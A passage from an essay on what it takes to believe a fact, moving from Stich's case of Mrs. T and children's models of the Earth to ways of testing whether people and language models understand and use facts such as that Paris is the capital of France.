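Stich uses the case to argue against one version of the representational account, in which a belief is a sentence stored in the mind and its causal potential determines which belief it is. Causal potential means everything the sentence would do in combination with other mental states, including states the person does not have. Stich's example is Otto, who believes that all men are mortal but has never heard of Socrates. Otto would conclude that Socrates was mortal if he learned that Socrates was a man, so he has the same belief about men as everyone else.

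The argument then runs as follows.

1. A stored sentence is the belief that McKinley was assassinated if it has the right causal potential.
2. Mrs. T's illness erased most of her other stored sentences but left this one unchanged. If she got the others back, she would again conclude from it that McKinley is dead.
3. On this account, therefore, she still believes that McKinley was assassinated.
4. People firmly deny that she believes it.
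5. So when people judge what someone believes, they take into account her other beliefs, and not only the causal potential of one state.

Stich calls this dependence on surrounding beliefs holism. The second step is an assumption about Mrs. T's brain, and he admits that neurologists are far from knowing what happens in such cases. The conclusion also applies only to the ordinary concept of belief. A representationalist could reply that Mrs. T still believes the statement and that people are wrong to deny it, but then saying she "believes" it would tell a listener very little about her.

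On the dispositional account, as in most people's judgment, Mrs. T does not believe the statement. She is still disposed to say the sentence but has lost nearly all the other dispositions that go with believing it. For example, she would not be surprised to hear that McKinley was coming to dinner. She would need to relearn a great deal to get the missing dispositions back, so they are not just temporarily hidden, as they might be by a bribe or an attack of panic.

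Stich thinks milder cases are common. His eight-year-old son could assert that E = mc², but Stich was strongly inclined to say that the belief behind this was radically different from the one his son would express with the same formula after studying science for another decade or two. The state behind the assertion might hardly change in that time. The boy would mainly acquire other beliefs about energy, mass and light that connected to it.

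### How many surrounding beliefs are enough?

Stich does not say how many related beliefs a person must hold, and any strict rule would have absurd results. If every related belief were required, Mrs. T would have stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated as soon as she forgot how long a president's term lasts, and no two people would share a belief about him. The loss that mattered was her understanding that someone who has been assassinated is dead.

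Other examples in the same chapter suggest that people often require very little understanding before they say that someone believes a statement. John, an American who dislikes vegetables, has heard that chicory is bitter. He has never knowingly seen or tasted it and could not tell it from endive. Stich's American informants still found it natural to say that John believes chicory is bitter. Stich also finds it natural to say that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would form the same belief as a sighted, hearing person if both were told that there is a cat in the next room. He adds that many people become uneasy about such claims when the conversation draws attention to what a blind person cannot see.

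In other cases people give no settled answer. Stich imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen differs radically from ours but who agree that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. Asked whether these scientists share our belief, people tend to say both yes and no. This suggests that understanding comes in degrees and how much someone needs depends on why we are asking. John, for example, understands enough about chicory to refuse a salad but not enough to pick some.

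### Has Mrs. T lost a belief or a concept?

People might also deny that Mrs. T has the belief because she has lost the concept of assassination, and nobody can believe something about assassination without that concept. This would explain their reaction without supposing that beliefs in general depend on related beliefs.

The two explanations differ only if having a concept is more than knowing some central facts about the thing. If having the concept of assassination is just knowing that it is a kind of killing, that killing causes death and so on, then losing the concept is the same as losing the surrounding beliefs. But if a concept is a mental symbol that a person could keep after forgetting those facts, Mrs. T might still have the concept, and the objection would fail.

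Explaining death and assassination to her again might have shown what was left of the old state. If she had then concluded at once that McKinley was dead, that would have been some evidence that the state had kept its causal potential. If she had first needed to hear his story again, the old sentence was probably only a string of words.

She may also have kept a different belief, that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true. Stich's son could similarly believe that "E = mc²" is true because scientists say so. These beliefs are real and could be well founded, but they are about sentences. A pupil who knows only that the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" earns a mark also has a belief about a sentence.

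### Do other people judge as Stich does?

Stich's evidence about Mrs. T comes from asking people informally, and he warns that people's intuitions about belief can change with the framing of the question. Hewson, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief* (1994), tested another of his examples, not Mrs. T, on 150 people, most of whom took part by email.

In this example Tom, who lives in our time, has heard a few facts about President Eisenhower under the nickname "Ike". Dick, a young Victorian, has heard the same things about an English politician with the same nickname. Each says that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. Stich reported that most people he asked were inclined to say that Tom and Dick had different beliefs. In Hewson's study, 40 per cent of those who read Stich's version said the beliefs were the same, 37 per cent said they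 were different, and 23 per cent gave no clear answer.

Hewson also wrote a story in which two women each look out of a window and think "there goes Sam". One sees Sam, and the other sees his identical twin, Jim. When both women already knew Sam, 69 per cent of people said that the women had the same belief. This fell to 44 per cent in a version where the woman who saw Sam had never met him and used the name "Sam" for Jim.

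These results count against Stich's claim that people usually distinguish beliefs by which person or thing they are about, but they are much less of a problem for the argument from Mrs. T. A substantial number of Hewson's participants said that they could not tell whether two people shared a belief without knowing more about what else each believed. Some thought that Tom's and Dick's beliefs differed because the two men would have had such different ideas of golf. These participants took surrounding beliefs into account without prompting, much as Stich supposed. Still, his informal finding that nearly everyone denies that Mrs. T has the belief should be treated with caution, since his impression about Ike did not hold up.

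### Children who say that the Earth is round

Unlike Mrs. T, who had lost the beliefs that gave her sentence its meaning, a child may have plenty of surrounding beliefs that are wrong. In *Mental models of the earth* (1992), Vosniadou and Brewer interviewed 60 American children in the first, third and fifth grades. Many said that the Earth is round, as adults teach. The interviewers then asked questions whose answers the children were less likely to have learned, such as where people would end up if they walked in a straight line for many days, and whether the Earth has an edge they could fall off. They also asked the children to draw the Earth and show where people live.

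Some children who had said "round" also said that the Earth has an edge. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that many of these children were not simply confused, but were consistently using a mental model other than a solid sphere with people living all over its surface. They identified five such models:

- a flat rectangle;
- a flat disc, which is round in the way that a coin is;
- two Earths, a round one up in the sky and a flat one on which people live;
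- a hollow sphere, with people living on flat ground inside it;
- a sphere flattened at the top and bottom, where people live.

They explained the last three as attempts to combine what adults had taught the children with what the children already assumed, such as that the ground is flat. On this reading, a child who says that the Earth is round and pictures a hollow ball has a belief about the Earth's shape, but not the one her teacher would suppose.

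This reading is disputed. Kampeza and Ravanis (2012), in *Children's understanding of the earth's shape*, contrast the mental-model account with a fragmentation account, in which young children have separate pieces of knowledge about the Earth but no coherent picture of it. *Is the world round or flat?* tested the mental-model account on 59 children aged six to eight and 33 adults, who answered multiple-choice questions and picked from a set of three-dimensional models. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers.

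Drawing tasks can underestimate what a child understands, and choosing between models can overestimate it. A child who has to draw people on a globe may put them on a flat patch because the task puzzles her or she can't draw them upside down, while a child who picks a sphere from a tray may only be recognising the globe in her classroom. Someone who wants to know what a particular child means by "round" should therefore use both kinds of question and check whether the answers are consistent. If a child picks the sphere, says that a long straight walk leads back to the start and denies that there is an edge, her teacher has good reason to think that she means what adults mean by the word.

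### Language models that define a term and misapply it

Examiners can usually test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. The correct pattern is five, seven and five, so a question about the pattern will expose the mistake, and the student's own haikus will all be wrong in the same way.

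They express this formally. Let *X* be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each string in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of all interpretations that humans might have. A keystone *S* is then a smallest set of strings for which this holds:

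if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A human who answers all the keystone questions for a concept correctly must understand it. A language model may have interpretations that no human would have, so it may pass the same questions and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that were only façades. Correct answers to an ideal set of keystone questions would therefore be conclusive evidence that a person understands the concept, but possibly quite weak evidence that a model does.

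They took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Whenever a model had given a correct definition, the researchers also scored it on three ways of using the concept:

| Task | Overall failure score | Share of answers that were wrong |
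|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification score is double the error rate, so a score of 1 means the model did no better than guessing between yes and no. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

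Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering, did so in about 2 per cent or less. So some models had no single interpretation of a concept, not even a mistaken one, while others were nearly consistent.

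In a further test, models wrote new questions about concepts that they had already handled correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because they count grading a correct answer as wrong as misunderstanding too. But a model can make that mistake and still understand the concept. In their example, Claude correctly described two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers as third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. It could have understood what a cousin is and miscounted the generations, as people often do.

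### How different are people?

The weakest part of this work is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. It also objects that doubling the error rates makes the failures look larger, and halves the rates for all three tasks to correct for this. But only the classification rates were doubled, so the post understates the error rates on the other two tasks by half. Its author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did.

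Two other studies suggest that people are less consistent than the keystone idea assumes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in people and language models when they reasoned about everyday situations, such as what happens to soup on the table when someone turns on the stove. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the questions again (a correlation of 0.60), so they were not just guessing or failing to pay attention. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and models explicitly ranked what distinguishes one emotion from another, and also made judgements that revealed these distinctions indirectly. The average correlation between the rankings and the judgements was as high as 0.55 for models but only 0.06 for people. People can evidently use words such as "guilt" and "shame" without being able to say how they differ, so a poor definition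 is weak evidence that a person does not understand a word.

Newer results suggest that the gap between stating and applying is real but varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character knows with how well they use this to predict or judge what the character does. For instance, a model might recognise that a shopper can't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, but still predict that she will put it back. On one set of questions, a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4 per cent of the time but applied them correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On another set, the gaps were never larger than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at one kind of application than at recognition. Some interventions recovered part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models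 already had some of the ability but didn't always use it.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models have separate pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the understanding models show in use is real but uneven, and depends on the statistics of their training data. This second conclusion fits the varied results better. The seven models in the original study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. A model's correct definition of a term should still not count for much as evidence of understanding until the model has also applied the term correctly.

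### Questions to ask about Paris

Mancoridis and colleagues say that a single fact, such as the year Abraham Lincoln was born, is not a concept, because no general rule goes with it. The fact that Paris is the capital of France has no general rule either, but the word "capital" does, and someone can apply that rule to countries she has never heard of. An invented country makes the best test, because a wrong answer about a real one may only show that the speaker doesn't know much geography.

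| Question | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| A country's president, parliament and ministries are in the small town of Aldor. Its largest city is Brenn. Which is probably the capital? | If she answers "Brenn", she may take "capital" to mean the largest city. |
| Is France a city, a country or a continent? Can you name anything else in it? | If she has no idea, "France" may be only a sound in a memorised sentence. |
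| Could someone live in Paris? Would they be living in France? | If she says no to the first, she may not know that Paris is a place. If she says no only to the second, she may be thinking of another Paris, or may not understand how cities and countries are related. |
| What would have to happen for Paris to stop being the capital? | If she answers "another city would have to grow bigger", this supports the first diagnosis. If she can't answer at all, she may not know what the sentence claims. |

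The Aldor question includes the word "probably" because the rule has exceptions. Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, but the government sits in The Hague. Someone who hesitates for that reason understands the word "capital" well.

A speaker who fails only on "capital" is like the child with the hollow Earth. If she consistently picks the largest city, she probably believes that Paris is the largest city in France, which is true but is not what her sentence means. A speaker who fails on all three words is closer to Mrs. T, and her statement is hardly any evidence of a belief about France. It matters much less if a speaker can't find France on a map. Similarly, John can have a belief about chicory without being able to recognise it.

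A child who cannot explain what a capital is may still choose Aldor, and that choice should count for more than the missing explanation. If she doesn't choose it, the question is worth asking again in simpler words or with a drawing, in case she did not understand it.

With a language model, the definition should count least, since it is the part most likely to appear ready-made in the training data. A better test is to have the model invent several countries, each with a capital that is not the largest city, and then ask it in separate conversations, without its earlier answers, which city is the capital. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a model relies on a concept to produce an output and then evaluates that output under a related prompt. If the model always chooses the largest city, it has probably misunderstood the concept. If its choices are inconsistent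 across conversations, it may have no stable interpretation of "capital", and its correct sentence about Paris is then poor evidence that it would recognise a capital elsewhere.

Answering these questions correctly shows that a speaker understands the sentence, but she could still think it false. It also doesn't show how readily she combines the fact with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions, which Stich calls inferential integration.

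## Checking that the fact is used in further inferences

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used inferential integration to distinguish beliefs from other mental states that carry information. One of his examples is the information speakers have about grammar. People can tell at once that a new sentence is ungrammatical, presumably because they have stored something about the rules of their language, but most could not state those rules. Stich calls such states subdoxastic (roughly, "below belief"). They help produce beliefs, such as the belief that a sentence is ungrammatical, but are not beliefs themselves.

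Stich compares an ordinary speaker with a linguist. Both have stored a certain rule of grammar, but only the linguist also believes that it is a rule. Both then learn that if this rule exists, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but the ordinary speaker will not, because her stored rule affects only how she understands and judges sentences. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

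One successful inference is therefore not enough. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that whatever the mind uses as data for inference is a belief, so he counted even the stimulation of the retina as one. Stich accepts that seeing may involve inference but denies that its data are beliefs, because they lead to only a narrow range of conclusions. Someone who used "Paris is the capital of France" only in geography quizzes would likewise be using it too narrowly for it to count as a belief. A good test needs several consequences from different subjects, such as travel, politics and history.

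Stich thinks that beliefs also differ from subdoxastic states in that people can normally report their beliefs. In his examples, states that people cannot report are also poorly integrated, and he suspects that this is not a coincidence. A speaker who says that Paris is the capital but never uses the fact can report a state that is poorly integrated. Stich does not discuss such a speaker, but on the dispositional account she is an in-between case.

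### Designing a test

One way to build a test is to describe a traveller who is choosing between Lyon, Paris and Marseille and wants to avoid the French capital, then ask the speaker which city the traveller should skip.

1. Choose a conclusion that needs the fact and one other premise. The fact here is that Paris is the capital, and the other premise is that avoiding a city means leaving it off the itinerary.
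2. Leave the fact out of the question. The question can mention the French capital but must not say which city that is.
3. Check the other premise separately. Ask which city the traveller should skip if she wants to avoid Marseille. Someone who gets this wrong has trouble with the question, whatever she knows about capitals.
4. Rule out a memorised answer. The speaker should not be able to get the answer from words that she has often met together.
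5. Change the fact and ask again. If the French government had moved the capital to Lyon last year, the traveller should skip Lyon. A speaker who still answers "Paris" was probably not relying on which city is the capital.

The traveller question is poor at ruling out memorised answers, because "French capital" and "Paris" appear together so often. Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss a similar problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A language model could answer "the United States" without working out the year, because it links the actress with that country. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions in which the name and the answer may have appeared together in the training data.

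Few testers can search a model's training data to check whether it could have memorised an answer, but they can invent a premise to combine with the fact. For example, a tester could say that Dana works in her firm's Lyon office, Amir in its Paris office and Mei in its Marseille office, then ask which of them works in the French capital. The model can't have memorised the answer, "Amir", because the premise is new. A pupil who had learned "Paris is the capital of France" as mere words might still find the answer by matching "Paris" in the two sentences, so this test does not replace the questions about what "capital" means.

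Changing the fact also has a limitation. When the question supplies the new capital, a correct answer shows that the speaker can reason from a fact she is given, but not that she used her own stored fact the first time. The comparison is most informative when she fails to switch to Lyon.

### What score to expect

Suppose a speaker names the right capital for 95 per cent of countries and gets the other premise right 95 per cent of the time. If her errors are independent, she will have both premises right for about 90 per cent of the combined questions (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). If she then answered only 60 per cent of those questions correctly, that would suggest she can state many facts that she does not use in this inference.

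The prediction hardly depends on whether the errors are independent. She would have both premises right 90 per cent of the time if the two kinds of error never fell on the same question, and 95 per cent if they always did. Missing premises could therefore explain at most 10 points of her 40-point shortfall, so something else must explain at least 30.

She may find the longer question confusing. To check this, the tester can put both premises into the question. If her score rises to about 90 per cent, she can do the reasoning and was failing to use what she knew. If it stays at 60, the difficulty is with the question or the reasoning, and her use of stored facts remains untested.

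A multiple-choice test can also overstate how often she uses the facts. If she guesses between three options whenever she fails to use them, a score of 60 per cent means that she used them on only 40 per cent of the questions. She guessed on the other 60 per cent and got a third of those right, which added 20 points.

The number of questions also matters. A speaker whose true rate of correct answers is 90 per cent will get three or fewer right out of five about 8 per cent of the time, so a score that low doesn't show much. She will get six or fewer right out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time.

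### Editing a fact inside a language model

With a language model, an investigator can change the stored fact itself. Knowledge editing changes what a model says about a particular fact after its original training, often by adjusting a small part of the network. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether the consequences of the fact change as well. One possible edit in their data makes London the capital of France. Their criteria would lead to questions such as these:

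| What the question checks | Question after the edit | Answer that fits the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the edit with a fact about London | Which river runs through the capital of France? | The Thames |
| Combining the edit with a fact about somewhere else in France | What is the capital of the country that Marseille is in? | London |
| Recognising France under another name | What is the capital of the French Republic? | London |
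| Leaving unrelated facts alone | What is the currency of France? | The euro |

They also tested simple logical consequences. For instance, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, that brother should have Prince as a sibling, and Prince should keep his existing siblings.

Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly. They counted a test question only if the model had given the relevant facts correctly before the edit. If a model could not name the river that runs through London before the edit, failing to name the Thames afterward would not count against it.

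On average, the editing methods scored between 38 and 66 per cent. The models nearly always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the same subject, with scores of at least 86.8 per cent. They did much worse on questions that combined the edit with another fact. GPT-2, the oldest model tested, averaged between 14 and 39 per cent on these, depending on the editing method and the kind of combination.

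Cohen and colleagues got better results by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the model. This beat ROME, one of the editing methods, by 29 percentage points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. So these models could draw many inferences from a fact in the prompt that they failed to draw when the fact was edited into them.

This is good evidence that a model can state a fact without using it. It is weaker evidence about facts that a model learned in the ordinary way, because editing may damage the model. When Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 failures, they found that models edited with ROME had kept the old answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, the models declined to answer, made a new mistake or produced irrelevant text. An edited model might still say that the Seine runs through the French capital because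 it stored that consequence separately from the fact about Paris, but this would not explain the failures in which the old answer was lost.

The consequences of an edit can also be unclear. If London became the capital of France, someone might reasonably ask whether France had annexed it. Cohen and colleagues used fixed rules to decide what should follow from each edit, but moving the capital to Lyon, which is already in France, would make a cleaner test. The models they tested all date from 2023 or earlier, and ROME worked better on larger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Researchers were still working on the problem when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared.

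### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned "A is B" may not even be able to answer a question that starts from B. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. For example, a model trained on "Oskar Lind is the mayor of Brenn" might correctly say what office Lind holds but be unable to name the mayor of Brenn. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that researchers have found the effect in models trained on ordinary text, models trained on large amounts of artificial text, and models fine-tuned on invented facts.

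Paris is a poor test for this, because a model will have read both "Paris, the capital of France" and "the French capital, Paris" countless times. The tester should instead choose a less familiar fact and ask about it in both directions. A failure in one direction does not show that the model lacks the fact. Someone who has learned German from a word list may know at once that *Hund* means "dog" and still struggle to produce *Hund* when asked for the German word. But the failure does show that the fact is harder to retrieve than a correct statement suggests, and an inference may need to retrieve it in the harder direction.

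### Two-step questions without written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Balesni and colleagues tested whether models could combine two facts without doing this. They invented 693 sets of facts, each about a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on all the separate facts, with each fact worded in 30 ways.

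For 450 of these sets, the training also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" This gave the models a chance to learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, Balesni and colleagues used the combined question only in the test.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on new questions that combined them when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. Two changes to the training did not help. One forced the model to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces, so that it could look them up in the right order. The other rewarded it for representing the spouse internally partway through.

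But the models sometimes succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when only one of the facts was invented. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked it who had created her favourite language. The model already knew many facts about real languages, but it could not have memorised the combined answer, because the woman did not exist.

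On these questions the model got the invented facts right more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. If it always combined the facts it knew, it would score about 64 per cent. It scored about 20 per cent, roughly a third of that. This is still far above the near-zero score with two invented facts, and Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine facts without writing out the steps. An early version of their work was called *The Two-Hop Curse*, which fits these mixed results less well than the later title.

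### Newer results on combining facts

Two studies from 2026 confirm that models can store facts without being able to combine them, and help explain why. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, university, friend and enemy. In one version, the model answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts correctly, but only about 1 per cent of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

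Karmim and colleagues then added combined statements about some of the people to the training text. One such statement might give the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend without naming the friend. With the best mixture of formats, the model correctly answered 76 per cent of two-step questions about people who had appeared in combined statements, even though its later question-and-answer training had not covered those people. For people who had never appeared in a combined statement, the score stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every version. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

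Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside a small eight-layer model trained on artificial facts. To use Russ and Hay as the example, the model could learn to say where Russ's spouse was born if Hay's birthplace had already been the last step in other two-step questions. It could do this even if no two-step question in its training had used Russ's marriage to Hay. But if Hay's birthplace had appeared only as a separate fact, the model stayed near chance however long they trained it.

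According to Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers correctly identify Hay in both cases. The upper layers then have to look up where she was born, but they have never learned to do this from a separate fact. When the model is simply asked where Hay was born, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output. Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the upper four layers reused the settings of the lower four. This let the model apply the same look-up process twice, and it did much better on the questions it had failed.

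This is close to what Stich means by inferential isolation. The model can state where Hay was born, but it can use that fact in only some of the positions where an inference might need it. A representationalist could say that the model stores the right information, but that this information lacks part of the causal role of a belief.

Neither study shows what a large commercial model does. Karmim and colleagues argue that greater size would not solve the problem, but they tested models with at most 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Balesni and colleagues compared larger models on questions about real people and things, and thought the gap between answering at once and writing out the steps might shrink as models grow. However, larger models may have memorised more of the combined answers, which weakens this comparison.

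Paris is probably among the easiest cases, because ordinary text constantly combines the fact that it is the capital with facts about museums, ministries and trains. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such text can have the same effect as their specially written statements. If it can, a model might pass every test about Paris and still fail to use the fact that a city is the capital of a small country, if that fact appeared mostly in lists in its training text. Success with Paris is therefore weak evidence about how the model uses facts about other capitals.

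### From Dallas to Austin

A correct answer to a two-step question can come from two processes at once. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It can also go straight from Dallas to Austin, because the names often occur together. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind answers like this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Balesni and colleagues' summary of the findings, the model had circuits (connected parts of the network) that carry out the two steps in order, alongside circuits that take the shortcut.

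So the model may be using both reasoning and memory. If both circuits push towards "Austin", the model is using the fact about Texas, but it might have given the same answer without it. You can't tell from the answers alone how much each circuit contributes. Testing a city that is rarely mentioned with its state capital would weaken the shortcut and better show what the two-step circuit can do alone.

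Whether a model should have to answer immediately depends on what the tester wants to know. Under Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*, a model must commonly reach the conclusions its beliefs\* plainly imply, but it can write out the steps, as people do on paper. A model that first writes "The capital of France is Paris" and then crosses Paris off the itinerary has used the fact as background knowledge, since the question didn't supply it. Requiring an immediate answer is still useful for predicting what a model will do when nothing prompts it to stop and reason, such as when it writes a travel guide in one go.

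### People who do not combine their beliefs

People also hold beliefs that they have never considered together. The philosopher David Lewis admitted in 1982 that he had held inconsistent beliefs about which way streets and railways ran in Princeton. Someone's beliefs would be inconsistent in this way if she thought a street ran east to west, a railway ran north to south, and the two were parallel. She could rely on each belief for years on different journeys without noticing that they can't all be true.

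In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that people store information in separate fragments, and that circumstances determine which fragment they use. They use Lewis's case to argue against the view that people store their beliefs in a single connected web, where all of a person's beliefs guide her reasoning at once and, when one changes, the others adjust to stay consistent with it. On their account, a contradiction within one fragment triggers revision, but a contradiction between two fragments can last indefinitely. Copies of the same belief may also exist in several fragments, so changing one copy can leave the others unchanged.

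Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings, and learns in another room that the bell no longer brings food. When it returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Similar effects occur in people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the first lesson survived in a fragment that was inactive during the second.

These experiments are fairly indirect evidence about beliefs such as the one about Paris. The dog's response may be a simple association, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum deliberately leave open whether conditioning produces associations or beliefs. The dog might also have learned that the bell means food in one room and not in the other, which involves no contradiction. Lewis's case is more direct evidence against the web model, but it does not establish that he kept his beliefs in separate fragments. He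 may have had all of them in one place and never compared them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum acknowledge that they do not know what evidence could distinguish badly organised information from a poor way of searching it.

Even so, their theory gives a tester a good reason to vary the setting. Someone may use the fact about Paris when talking about politics but overlook it when planning a holiday. She has the fact and can reason with it, but does not use it everywhere. A tester who asked about only one setting would overestimate or underestimate her, depending on the setting.

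### What a failed inference can show

Stich did not claim that people draw every inference open to them. Someone can believe all the premises of a difficult proof without ever seeing what follows from them. Only a failure to draw an easy inference is much evidence against belief, and even that can happen because the speaker is hurried, has misread the question or lacks another premise the inference needs. A failure alone therefore cannot show that she doesn't believe the fact or hasn't stored it.

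A failure is weak evidence against belief when believers would often fail too, as with the flustered pupil, and believers are more likely to fail when they have to answer at once. The models studied by Balesni and colleagues failed when they had to answer at once but did well when they could write out the steps, so their failures are weak evidence that they lacked the facts.

If a speaker repeatedly fails to use the fact in reasoning about different subjects, even after we check that she has the other premises and give her enough time to think, that is good evidence that it is not part of her background knowledge. She may have stored the fact if she still states it correctly whenever someone asks, but she lacks much of the pattern that the dispositional account requires for belief.

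The tester can also draw the speaker's attention to the conflict and see how she responds. Suppose she recommends Paris to the traveller who wants to avoid the French capital. The tester can ask her which city is the capital and then let her reconsider. If she answers "Paris" and immediately withdraws the recommendation, she can use the fact but had overlooked it. If she answers "Paris" and sees no reason to change her advice, she has either misunderstood what the traveller wants or not connected the sentence with the city she is recommending.

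## Checking whether people act on what they say

Suppose a traveller in Marseille loses her passport. A police officer tells her that her country's embassy is in the French capital, and she takes the next train to Paris. If she were wrong about the capital, she would waste a day and the price of a ticket. She would risk neither if she were only advising an imaginary tourist. Her choice therefore seems to be good evidence that she believes Paris is the capital.

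An action is good evidence of what someone believes only if we know what she wants. Beliefs and desires produce actions together, so the same action can fit opposite beliefs if the person's aims are different. A woman who wants to visit the capital of France will go to Paris if she believes it is the capital, but a woman who thinks the capital is Lyon will also go to Paris if she wants to see the Louvre.

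Some invented figures show how much the traveller's purpose matters. Suppose that 95 per cent of travellers who need the embassy and believe Paris is the capital go to Paris, compared with 10 per cent of those who need the embassy but don't believe it. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, so seeing a traveller go to Paris would raise a 50 per cent estimate that she has the belief to 90 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of travellers on holiday go to Paris, whatever they believe about the capital. For them the ratio is 1, and the trip is no evidence of the belief. An observer who thinks the two purposes equally likely, whatever the traveller believes, should average the figures, which gives 77.5 per cent for believers and 35 per cent for the rest. The ratio is then about 2.2, and the estimate rises only to 69 per cent.

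The observer can ask the traveller about her aim, but that means relying on her word again. Watching what she does when her aims change is a better test. If she believes Paris is the capital, she should go there when she needs the embassy and stay away when she wants to avoid the capital. If she goes both times, she may be going because she likes Paris.

She must also need the fact to decide where to go. If the officer had written down a Paris address, she could have found the embassy without any opinion about which city is the capital. And if she went to Lyon, she might just have boarded the wrong train.

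### What can hide a belief

A person can believe something and still not act on it, for at least four reasons:

- She has another aim. Ryle wrote that someone who believes the ice is thin will skate warily and warn other skaters. But as Schwitzgebel points out in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he might keep quiet because he would enjoy watching them fall in.
- Habit takes over. Ben, who read that the bridge was closed and drove towards it anyway, makes the same mistake again the next day in Schwitzgebel's fuller version of the story.
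- Her attention is elsewhere. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, describes borrowing cash from a friend in Baltimore because she had left her wallet in New Haven. While thanking him, she searched her bag for the wallet so that she could put the money in it.
- She has no occasion to act. A vase can be fragile without ever breaking, and someone can believe for decades that Paris is the capital without ever needing an embassy.

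With enough excuses like these, an observer could defend any claim about what someone believes. Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation it protects useless. Habit could explain one wrong turn. But Ben also forgets to allow extra time for the longer drive, and he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route passes the shop. He is failing to account for the closed bridge when he plans as well as when he drives, and habit explains much less of the planning.

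### What does Juliet believe?

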